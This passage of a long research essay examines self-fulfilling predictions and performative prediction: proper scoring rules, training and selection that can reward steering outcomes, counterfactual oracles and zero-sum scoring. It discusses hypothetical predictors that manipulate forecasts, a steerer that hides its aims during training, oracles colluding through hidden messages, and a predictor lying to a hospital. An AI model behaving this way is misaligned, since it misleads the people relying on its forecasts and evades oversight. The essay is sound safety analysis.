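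However, none of the three fixed points has the lowest expected squared error. A forecast of 100% makes the probability of a run 94.6%, so its expected loss is only 0.054.

The calculus shows why this is typical. If a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has the best expected score, it must satisfy

G″(p) (p − f(p)) = G′(p) f′(p)

where G′ and f′ are slopes and G″ measures how sharply G curves. At a fixed point the left side is zero, so either G or f must be flat there. The 2% forecast in the opening example passes only because the event's probability does not change with small changes in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has the best score is zero.

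*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains the result through betting, because maximising a proper score is equivalent to trading in a suitable market. Suppose a candidate has a 60% chance of winning, and a trader owns 100 shares that each pay $1 if the candidate wins. If the trader buys another share for 62 cents, the higher price attracts attention and raises the candidate's chance to 61%. The trader expects to lose a cent on the new share but gain a cent on each of the other 100. The market price is now higher than the candidate's real chance, just as the best-scoring forecast can be. The post concludes that oracles (question-answering AI systems) that maximise such scores "essentially act like agents". This is right for a forecaster that considers its own influence when choosing a forecast, but not for one that takes outcomes as given.

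### How large is the error?

The same equation limits how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the probability it brings about. Under squared error, this gap is at most half the steepest slope of f. If moving the forecast by ten points moves the event's probability by 2.5 points, the best-scoring forecast may be off by up to 12.5 points. The logarithmic score reduces this to about five points, partly because it penalizes false certainty heavily. In simulations of yes-or-no events, the worst cases reached these limits whenever the slope was at most one half.

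For yes-or-no events, a specially designed proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule must then penalise the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A model trained this way might become much worse at forecasts where errors are penalised only lightly. The rule would also still favour the lowest or highest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error, and the unavoidable error grows with the forecaster's influence.

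To estimate the typical error, the researchers generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes, and found the best-scoring forecast in 948 of them. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The average was 0.10, roughly that of a forecast that puts one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The middle half of the errors lay between 0.04 and 0.14. Errors were larger when the forecaster had more influence, but they depended even more on where the fixed point was. They were largest when it was far from giving every outcome an equal chance.

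These figures show that substantial errors don't require an unusual reaction function. They are weaker evidence about real forecasters, because people's reactions are not random linear functions and the simulated forecaster had exact information about its own influence.

Boeken and colleagues studied a different remedy, in which the forecaster gives probabilities conditional on the variable through which its forecast affects the outcome. If a forecast affects a bank only through the central bank's decision to lend, the forecaster can state one probability of failure with a loan and another without. Both can then be correct whatever the forecaster announces. But they proved that the usual proper scoring rules still don't guarantee correct answers, because the correct answer may not score best.

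### What each procedure selects for

Ordinary gradient steps treat the outcome as given, so they don't reward a forecast for changing it. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that a forecaster trained this way can settle only at a fixed point, and that which one it reaches depends on where training starts and on the details of the procedure. Methods that try varied forecasts and reinforce those that score well can instead lead to the highest-scoring forecast, whether or not it is honest.

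A predictor that searches for fixed points internally could stop at the first one it finds, choose among several by score, or choose at random. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that choosing at random may be less dangerous than choosing by score, though the search for fixed points would still involve some optimisation.

The table applies each procedure to the opening example and to the newspaper's bank-run forecast, with squared error as the score.

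| Procedure | What decides | Opening example | Bank run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search that keeps the best-scoring forecast | The score, including the forecast's effect on the event | 2% | 100% |
| Small gradient steps with outcomes taken as given | The starting point | 2% from below 50%, otherwise 70% | 10% from below 60%, 90% from above |
| Internal search that stops at the first fixed point | The first guess and the order of the search | 2% or 70% | 10%, 60% or 90% |
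| Internal search that ranks fixed points by score | The score, among honest forecasts only | 2% | 10% or 90% (a tie) |
| Coin toss among fixed points | Chance | 2% or 70% | 10%, 60% or 90% |

Developers may combine these procedures without meaning to. Suppose they train many forecasters by gradient steps, each with different settings, publish each one's forecasts, and keep the one with the best total score on the events that follow. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such a search favours forecasters that improve their scores by changing outcomes, even if the gradient steps within each run give no credit for doing so. This gives some support to the withdrawn argument's claim about internal searches, because selecting between whole networks in this way directly rewards finding an easier fixed point, while gradient steps that take outcomes as given do not.

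## Can training teach a predictor to steer the world?

The same scoring rule rewards different behaviour depending on how developers use it to train or select a predictor. They could train a bank forecaster once on a fixed dataset, such as ten years of old records, which its outputs cannot alter. They could instead retrain it every month on whatever followed its latest forecasts, so that the data include the effects of those forecasts. Or they could select whole models on later performance, for example by running twenty forecasters in twenty cities for a year and keeping the one with the best score.

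### Two losses

An exchange on an online forum for AI safety research expressed the difference with two formulas. Let m be the model now in use, and let P_m be the distribution of queries x and outcomes y that arise while it is in use. Developers who fit a new model μ to these data minimise

L_m(μ) = E[ℓ(μ(x), y)], with x and y drawn from P_m

where ℓ scores a prediction against the outcome. Changing μ changes the predictions but not the data, because m produced the data. The other loss scores a model on the data that it produces itself:

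L(μ) = L_μ(μ)

Repeated retraining minimises L_m, each time with the latest model as m. L is the performative risk under another name.

Training usually follows a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the weights θ alters the loss fastest. As in the bank example, the gradient of L has one part that takes the outcomes as given and another that counts the model's effect on them:

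∇L = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ ∇ log P_θ]

The second part is the gradient through the world, which is zero for L_m because P_m does not depend on the new model's weights.

Developers also can't easily compute the second part. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards through a program's operations, which don't include the depositors who read the forecast. To account for the depositors, developers would have to add a model of them to the program, or vary the forecasts and observe what happens. Trying a small change to each weight separately would take a million and one runs for a model with a million weights.

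The same distinction applies to the computer itself. If certain weights made the hardware record a falsely low loss, backpropagation would still use the gradient of the loss as the code defines it, while trial and error would select weights by the recorded loss and so could favor the ones that cause the fault.

One participant argued that retraining is better described by a third quantity:

L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min over m of L_μ(m)

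This is how much worse μ does on its own data than the best-fitting model would. For the banks with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, it is (p − f(p))², which is 0.04 for the false forecast of 0 and zero for the accurate forecast of 0.4. Making the world easier to predict does not reduce this gap, because it lowers both terms. A critic objected that a model could also bring L* to zero by filling the world with noise, so that no rival could do better. The reply was that training would not settle at that solution, because if any pattern remained in the noise, the next gradient step would improve the prediction of that pattern and would not reward adding more noise.

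### Text that somebody has already written

A language model learns mainly by guessing the next word of existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this training consequence-blind, because no guess can change the text it is scored against. Bengio and colleagues seek a similar property, consequence invariance, for their predictor's whole training process.

Consequence-blind training still teaches a model to look ahead, which is different from choosing words for their effects. Predicting a chess player's next move may require working out how the opponent would answer. Training also adjusts a language model's internal computations to reduce error across the whole passage, so the model may give up a little accuracy on an easy word to prepare for a hard one later.

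A reply to the post shows why with a small model that predicts two numbers in turn from the same text. In the training data, the second number is always 0 if the first is 0, and is hard to predict if the first is 1. A model that could choose the first number would do best to choose 0. But during training, the part that predicts the second number receives the true first number from the data, whatever the model guessed. So guessing 0 too often makes the first prediction worse without making the second easier.

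According to an earlier argument about self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by filling in hidden parts of its data, the danger comes from how the system reasons. Suppose a system must name a promising material for solar cells, and its operators then give it papers about whatever it names. The papers on pyrite are confusing, while those on hematite are clear. If the system picks the overall story that seems most plausible, including the papers it would read next, the confusing papers count against pyrite, and it may name hematite because of the papers that would follow.

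A critic pointed out that this is a mistake in probability. If naming pyrite leads to confusing papers, the system should raise its estimate of seeing confusing papers, not its estimate for pyrite. The argument's author agreed, but expected a system that compares a handful of stories by rules of thumb to get this wrong sometimes, as people do. The author later treated it as one of many reasoning errors that training should gradually correct. That seems right as long as the training answers are already fixed, since the error then only makes predictions less accurate.

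### Data from deployment

The same author gave a different example in which training does not correct the distortion. Suppose traders secretly watch a model's forecasts of a share price, and whenever it forecasts a fall, their actions push the price up. Its forecasts of a fall are often wrong, while its forecasts of a rise seldom are. After enough updates, the model stops forecasting falls. Every update moves it toward what actually happened, and the bias comes from the traders.

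Recommender systems commonly learn from data of this kind. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes training logs shaped by the deployed system, users' past behaviour and the platform's filters. A recommender's results on such logs therefore don't reliably predict how it will do with live users.

Language models can enter the same loop. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (2026), Wang, Cai and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on synthetic data under simulated user feedback. For example, a group that a model served badly would send it fewer queries, and so supply less of the next round's data. Across three tasks, the loop increased what they call preference bias and decreased what they call disparate bias. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025)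 studied models trained on generated text and found that political bias shrank, grew or reversed depending on the political lean of the original human text. These mixed directions look like drift. If the models had been steering toward easier data, we would expect the changes to track how easy the data were to predict, and neither result suggests that they did.

### A game against one's own last move

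In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing only the training method can produce steering. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "hidden" if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.

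In their main test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −½. The learner is myopic, meaning that its training counts only the present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. It receives no observations, and its policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. Its last move is stored only in the state of the game.

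In a second test, the learner predicts two random quantities, each with a mean of zero, so the best forecast for both is 0. But if its forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but lowers the error in the next round.

With ordinary training, learners almost never cooperated in one test or shifted their forecasts to make the next round easier in the other. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each learner's own updates stayed myopic and the score stayed the same. Yet in large populations with short intervals between replacements, learners often cooperated or shifted their forecasts in this way. The experiments used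 populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. Larger populations made it more likely that some learner would begin cooperating and that selection would spread the behavior.

When selection compares learners over long intervals, it can count rewards that a myopic update ignores. But selection also favoured cooperation when it compared learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a correlation, since a learner that defects now probably also defected last round, which lowers its current reward. Suppose one of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns ½ while the others earn 0, so selection copies it. In the next round, the first defector earns −½. Soon both defectors score below the cooperators, and copies of the cooperators replace them.

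The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But a learner that mostly repeats its previous move usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −½ when it defects. In 10 of 30 runs, a myopic Q-learner cooperated most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. It mostly cooperated only when it started with one invented memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, it always came to defect.

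The Q-learner's calculation did not account for future rounds, but its cooperation depended on its moves influencing the next round. Without that influence, defecting would have kept its half-point advantage. Under the causal test, the learner and its training together adapted to the learner's influence, though by accident.

### Moving the learners around

The researchers' remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. With 100 learners and 100 copies, a learner that cooperates in one copy moves on before the next round, and another learner gets the benefit. This weakens selection for cooperation. Context swapping brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in both tests and eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

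Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender picked an article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. Users became more loyal to the service if the top article interested them, and seeing an article increased their interest in that type. A small neural network learned to predict the clicks. The researchers ran 20 trials in which they selected recommenders for accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without selection. Each trial used 20 recommenders.

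With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Because more accurate recommenders might change their audience more regardless of selection, the researchers compared recommenders of equal accuracy. With selection, the audience changed less when accuracy was below 60% and more when it was above 60%. The pattern held when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and loyalty changed faster than interests.

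Context swapping did not help here. The audiences in the different copies diverged, so a recommender that had adapted to one was poorly suited to the next. Without selection, the swaps mostly hampered learning, and with selection they barely reduced the change in the audience.

This is early evidence from small networks in simulated worlds. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users, so it doesn't measure how much real news feeds change them. It does show that selection can increase the change without any new objective. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) later treated auto-induced shift as one of two main problems that arise when data change. Researchers have also proposed running the game on language models, but the game tests learning methods, and its rewards don't affect a finished model unless someone describes them in a prompt or trains the model further.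 A language model that cooperated might also only be imitating people in its training text.

### Learning from reward without finding the best policy

Training by reward does not always teach a learner to exploit its influence, even when doing so would increase its reward. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied environments that respond to a learner's policy as well as to its individual actions. Their example is a self-driving car. If the car drives carefully on a day chosen at random, it reduces accidents and loses little time. But if other drivers know that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take much longer.

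Their simplest case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A player may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box worth 5. A predictor who knows the player's policy has put 10 in the closed box with probability p, where p is the player's probability of taking only that box. The closed box alone is then worth 10p on average, and both boxes are worth 5 + 10p. Taking both is always better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

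p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when the player always leaves the open box.

Bell and colleagues proved that if a learner estimates the value of each action, explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes, so the learner earns 5 instead of the 10 it would earn by taking one. The learner compares actions while holding its policy fixed, much as retraining compares forecasts while holding the data fixed.

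Krueger's game has the same structure. If a learner cooperates with a fixed probability p, defecting is always better by half a point, but the average reward is (p − 1)/2, which is highest when the learner always cooperates. The Q-learners that cooperated do not contradict the theorem, because they kept exploring at a constant rate, and the theorem applies to learners that eventually take only the action they rate highest.

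Some value learners never settle on a policy. In one problem, Death predicts a traveller's policy and goes to whichever of two cities the traveller favours. The best policy is to choose evenly at random, but a learner that nearly always picks its top-rated action can't do that, so its top-rated city keeps changing. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, learners cycled between moves for longer and longer periods.

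Earlier work cited by Bell and colleagues found that methods that assign values to whole policies can identify the best of those they consider. Selection between whole models is similar, which helps explain why it revealed an incentive that action-by-action learning had missed.

### Selection inside a training run

Developers now often train language models with a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. This selects among answers within a single model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it with a replicator equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour spreads according to how common it already is and how far its score exceeds the average. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation's predicted reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the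 actual gains across 318 runs.

Training can also spread a behaviour that earns no reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which a trait became more common if it tended to occur in high-scoring answers, even though the reward did not depend on it. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread. If a forecaster were trained this way, alarming or soothing forecasts could spread because they happened to be more accurate, but the training could not strengthen steering until some forecasts already showed it.

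*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. These models are much closer to current AI systems than a learner with one number is. The result suggests that prolonged training by reward can tie a model's outputs to how a grader will judge them. But a grader is a narrower target than the outside world, and o3 was not a pure predictor.

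### Would a predictor trained on old data steer later?

Training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward a model for influencing the world, but the model might still do so after deployment. One argument for expecting this is that a very capable predictor makes many small decisions about which inputs to examine and which calculations to pursue, and training has shaped all of them to serve accuracy. Such a predictor would also know that people act on forecasts. Once it could improve its accuracy by influencing people, the natural extension of its habits would be to do that too. The argument's author expects this by default but concedes that it isn't logically necessary.

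A critic replied that gradient descent builds abilities gradually, so a model would have to steer outcomes badly before it could steer them well. At that stage it would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a forecast meant to change the outcome. Suppose 40% of the banks in the old records failed. A forecast of 0 might have calmed depositors in real use, but the records are fixed, so in training it only raises the expected squared loss by 0.16 compared with a forecast of 40%. Even if the model did this in only one query in a thousand, the gradient would push against it, with no later benefit to offset the loss.

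The author replied that an early steerer need not make such attempts. While it is too weak to influence anything, it predicts well. By the time it can steer, it may recognise that it is in training and keep giving accurate forecasts until deployment. Training cannot separate it from an honest predictor, since both have the same loss.

This refutes the claim that training must remove every steerer, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. As the critic pointed out, a model that predicts well in training and then crashes, or outputs only pictures of paperclips, would have the same training loss as a hidden steerer. To expect training to produce the steerer, we would need a reason to think it more likely than these alternatives.

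The usual argument that training could produce a steering predictor appeals to simplicity. In a related discussion, one participant thought that a planner with a simple goal might be the simplest model that predicts well, and so the one training would find. Another replied that this is plausible for a robot that must plan to do its job, but that filling in old text requires no action in the world, so a model without such planning should be simpler. The first participant suspected that planning would add little complexity to a model that could already model the world and search for good explanations. Neither offered an experiment. The second participant's reply is a strong argument against steering that appears during training, and the case for a hidden steerer rests on an unproven guess about which models are simple.

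### Where these arguments need memory

| Route to steering | What carries the effect of an earlier output |
|---|---|
| Selection among whole models | The environment, which affects the scores that decide which models survive |
| Rewards that depend on policy | Other people's knowledge of how the system behaves |
| Trial and error with varied answers | The weights, which training updates after each score |
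| A hidden steerer trained on old data | Nothing, if a single answer is enough; otherwise traces in later queries |

None of these routes requires the predictor to keep a record between queries. The learner in Krueger's game kept no such record, and context swapping worked by separating it from the environment its last move had changed.

Statelessness would matter more for the hidden steerer. To behave well only in training, it has to tell training from deployment using evidence in the current query, such as a recent date or a news report about its own forecasts, because it cannot accumulate evidence across queries.

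## Do counterfactual questions remove the incentive to influence the world?

Influencing the world can improve a forecaster's score only if the score depends on what happens after people read the forecast. To remove this dependence, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. It is a question-answering system that earns credit for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer.

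The proposal for counterfactual questions starts from a deliberately pessimistic assumption. The oracle maximises reward, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade its readers to release it from their control, which would bring the highest reward of all. The operators could remove the incentive to manipulate by switching the oracle off before anyone read the answer, but the oracle would then gain nothing from a useful answer either.

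### Scoring only the unread answers

The counterfactual oracle keeps the shutdown but adds a lottery:

1. The operators ask about something measurable, F, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, o.
3. A random draw then hides the answer from everyone, with some small probability. This is the erasure event, E.
4. If the answer is hidden, an automated grader waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If not, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

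The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can't affect the draw. When the draw hides the answer, the answer can't affect F, because nobody has seen it. The best the oracle can do is to report its honest expectation of F, given that nobody reads the report.

The banks fail with probability 0.2 + 0.5p after a forecast of p. If hiding the forecast affects depositors in the same way as a forecast of 0, a fifth of the banks fail when the answer is hidden, so the oracle answers 0.2. When depositors read that answer, the probability of failure rises to 0.3. Answering 0 would keep depositors calmer, but the oracle gets no reward for that, and its expected squared loss on hidden answers would rise from 0.16 to 0.20.

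The oracle also gives the right result under the causal test of agency, because its answer would still be 0.2 if depositors became twice as sensitive to forecasts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a causal diagram. The answer's effects on the actual world don't change the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

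Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions were hidden, profits ranged from 0 to 25. When investors read a prediction, the profit became 70% of its hidden level plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. Under this formula, a fully trained network's published prediction for the most profitable company would be 7.5 too low. A correct public prediction existed for every company (10.5 for the one that would have made 6), but the training did not reward the network for finding it. The experiment illustrates the arithmetic well, but it doesn't test safety, because such a simple network could not have manipulated anyone.

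### What the argument assumes

The grader has to be secure, and the oracle must be unable to affect the outcome except through its answer. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) translated the design into ordinary machine learning. Developers train continually on a random sample of live questions and keep the oracle's answers to those questions hidden until the outcomes are known. The grader then only has to measure the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner objected that the grader would still be a physical device that a capable enough system might tamper with. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimise for tampering, so the worry is about what goals a trained system might pick up by accident.

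The outcome must also be measurable when nobody has read the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to try the treatment even when the draw hides the answer.

The most important assumption is that each question is scored alone. Suppose training instead rewarded the total score over two days. If depositors read an answer of 0 today, they stay calm, and tomorrow's hidden risk falls from 20% to, say, 10%. This reduces tomorrow's unavoidable squared loss from 0.16 to 0.09. The gain of 0.07 exceeds the 0.04 that the false answer adds to today's loss, so the oracle would get a better total score by giving the false answer. Rarer erasures would not help, since they shrink the added loss and the gain almost equally.

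Scoring each question separately may not remove the incentive to influence later ones. A commenter on Dai's post described a procedure that replaces all of a model's weights with random ones whenever it fails on a question, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Each decision depends on a single question, but the models that survive are those that keep succeeding, which may include models whose published answers make later questions easier. Dai pointed out that gradient descent does not have this flaw because it penalises any loss of accuracy on the current question.

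The lottery also makes it harder for a hidden steerer to predict honestly only during training. Because the draw comes after the answer, the model can't tell from the query whether its answer will be used for training. If it tried to calm depositors with a forecast of 0, training would sometimes penalize that forecast and make the behavior less likely. But if the draw hides 1% of answers, people would read about 99 manipulative answers for each one that training corrects. That may be tolerable if the forecasts are only slightly biased, but not if a single answer could do lasting damage.

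### An answer about the wrong world

Heitzig objects that someone who reads a counterfactual answer knows that its premise is false. The bank's depositors want to know how likely failure is now that they have all seen the forecast, and 20% is the wrong answer to that question.

They can't easily correct it themselves. If they all work out that 30% of the banks will fail and act on that figure, the failure rate rises again. Repeated corrections bring it to 40%, just as yearly retraining did.

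A warning, however, should often describe the world in which nobody reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. In the example of the central bank that lends whenever a forecast reaches 20%, no public forecast could be correct. A counterfactual oracle reports the 30% risk without a loan, the bank lends, and the risk falls to 10%. The answer is wrong about what happens next, but it gives the bank the information it needs, which is the risk if it doesn't lend.

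The objection is more serious when earlier answers have lasting effects on the world. The lottery hides one answer, but it doesn't remove the effects of answers people read last year. Take the banks for which half of last year's failure rate carries over and half responds to the new forecast. If the rate starts at 20%, the oracle's first answer is 20% and the actual rate becomes 25%. Its next answer is 22.5%, and the rate becomes about 28%. If we ignore the rare hidden years, the answers settle near 27% and the failure rate at a third. This rise is drift, because the oracle gains nothing from it and would not adapt if the rise stopped. Removing the incentive to influence depositors therefore does not prevent it.

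### When hidden answers are rare or strange

If the oracle learns only from hidden answers, and the draw hides one in a hundred, an oracle that makes one forecast a day gets three or four training examples a year. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a forum discussion, adds that a learning system could wrongly infer from the zero rewards for published answers that those answers were bad. Developers can avoid this by skipping the update whenever people read the answer. They can also train the system on old data first and use the draw to keep it up to date.

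A more awkward problem is that operators want answers, especially to their most important questions. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect them to ask again when the draw hides an answer, perhaps in different words. The grader would then score the hidden answer in a world where people had read a later answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden.

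For the banks, suppose the operators break this rule once. The second oracle answers 20%, depositors read it, and 30% of the banks fail. An oracle that anticipates this will answer about 30% the first time, and when that answer is published, 35% fail. If the operators always ask until they get an answer, and the oracle gives the same one each time, the only correct answer is 40%, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid. The harm depends on how people react, though. If a forecast of 2% leaves an event's probability at 2%, asking twice changes nothing.

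Telling a model to assume that no one will read its answer may also make the answer strange. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider asking a language model to predict a world in which people ignore its predictions. Since people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, the model might predict a world where something has gone badly wrong, such as a takeover by a deceptive AI, and then output what that AI would write.

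A lottery that people have publicly committed to gives the model a more ordinary explanation for an unread answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover that suppresses the answer has a probability of one in a million, and that ordinary neglect is just as unlikely. An unread answer should then raise the model's probability of a takeover to one half. If a lottery also hides one answer in a hundred, that probability should rise only to about one in ten thousand. Hubinger and colleagues recommend such a lottery but remain pessimistic, because the model must also believe that the draw was truly random and not tampered with. This worry applies mainly to models that infer the unread world from a description, since an oracle trained on real erasures has seen many ordinary ones.

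*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the system's model of the world, so people can read every answer. But the system's predictions about what would happen if no one read an answer can no longer be checked against outcomes, so their accuracy depends on how well the system models people's reactions.

### Oracles that help each other

When two oracles cover the same subject, hiding one's answer still leaves the other's for people to read. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices for the case where nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. The two answers are then consistent only at a fixed point.

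The same thing would happen if two newspapers each published a counterfactual forecast from their own oracle and depositors followed the average of the forecasts they could see. When the draw hides one newspaper's forecast, depositors follow the other's. Each oracle therefore answers 0.2 plus half of the other's answer, so both forecast 40%, and 40% of the banks fail when the forecasts are published, compared with 30% if there were a single oracle. Neither oracle chooses its forecast to cause the extra failures, and a designer who examined either one alone would find nothing wrong with it.

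The newspapers could fix this by using the same draw, so that both forecasts disappear together. But this requires competitors to cooperate, and it fails if a third newspaper stays out. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. Rubi and Johannes note that developers can't train for this by lottery, since no random draw can produce such a world. They also note that predictions about such a world would be less useful for answering questions about ours.

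Oracles might also cooperate on purpose. In an argument from an online forum, each of two oracles hides in its answer a design for a dangerous AI that would reward the other oracle. If the draw withholds the first oracle's answer but people read the second's, the first gets its reward. Neither oracle gains directly from hiding a design, because its published answers earn nothing. It would do so only if it reasoned that a similar oracle would probably make the same choice. An oracle that considers only what its answer causes has no such reason, although the same forum writer later argued that a partner that can commit first could still get it to cooperate. Training that scores each question alone would penalise any accuracy lost to the hidden message, but the loss could be very small if the message were hidden in the last digits of a forecast.

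A similar worry arises about one oracle over time. A participant in the discussion *Oracle paper* asked why an oracle would not give the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody read it. The reply was that the reward covers only the current question, and that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. This is a good reply if training really produces an oracle that optimizes only for the current question. Cooperation between oracles seems a less likely danger than the newspapers' problem, which requires no special reasoning and would occur whenever two oracles were honest.

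### Asking about every option

People can also build an agent around an honest oracle. They list the actions open to them, ask the oracle how well each would turn out, and take the one it predicts will turn out best. The oracle has no incentive to favor any action, but the system as a whole selects actions for their outcomes.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a predictor that forecasts only what cameras will show. If its users always choose the action predicted to produce the most happy people, they may end up with people who merely look happy on camera. Likewise, a bank supervisor who searched thousands of policies for the lowest predicted rate of recorded failures might find one that lowers the rate by changing how banks record failures, even if every forecast in the search were accurate. Counterfactual scoring was not meant to prevent this, since the goal comes from the person who chose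 what to search for.

Asking about options also gives the predictor a new kind of influence. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital whose patients have a 90% chance of dying under normal care and a 20% chance with extra care. The hospital asks for both probabilities and chooses the option with the lower predicted risk. If the predictor is honest, the patients get extra care, and its expected squared loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But it could claim that extra care would raise the risk to 95%. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected loss would be only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The hospital wouldn't discover the lie, because no patient would receive the extra care.

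Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a decision-maker relies on a single predictor and always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest predictions.

### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two, each gets its own score minus its rival's, so the scores always add up to zero. If the chosen treatment leads to death with probability f, and the predictors gave p and q for that treatment, the difference between their expected squared losses is

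[f(1 − f) + (f − p)²] − [f(1 − f) + (f − q)²] = (f − p)² − (f − q)²

The term for the outcome's unpredictability, f(1 − f), cancels. A predictor that pushes the hospital toward a more predictable outcome improves its rival's score by the same amount, so it gains nothing.

This doesn't stop both predictors from telling the same lie, so the hospital also needs a decision rule. It considers only the most favourable prediction for each treatment and picks the treatment that looks best. If both predictors claim that extra care leads to a 95% risk, either can score better by telling the truth. The hospital would follow the honest prediction of 20% and give the extra care, and the honest predictor would beat the other by 0.75², or about 0.56. If a predictor exaggerated the benefits of normal care, the hospital would choose that care, and the predictor would lose to an honest rival once the patients'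 outcomes were known.

Hudson proved that under these rules honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would take if it knew the truth, and the predictions for that action are honest. Hudson also proved that only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident.

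Predictions about the options not taken may still be somewhat wrong, because there is no outcome to check them against. The decision-maker can improve these predictions by sometimes choosing at random among the options it finds acceptable. With a single predictor, however, randomising works only if every option, including disastrous ones, has some chance of being chosen.

To test the idea, Hudson trained neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately gave the networks credit for influencing a simulated user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the action the user took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell sharply. The benefit to the user stopped growing at about the time that fall began. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the benefit kept rising. In a second experiment,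 Hudson used networks that had already learned to mislead. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network removed this behavior faster and more fully than simply withdrawing the credit for influence.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a very small setting. The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities, and Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work. It also assumes that the listed actions cover every way a prediction can affect the outcome. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a prediction may still influence what she orders. More detailed lists help, and a decision-maker can search a thousand options in about ten comparisons. But the method suits a hospital or a central bank much better than a crowd of depositors. No single depositor decides how much money leaves the bank, so the predictors would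 have to give a separate probability for every possible level of withdrawals.

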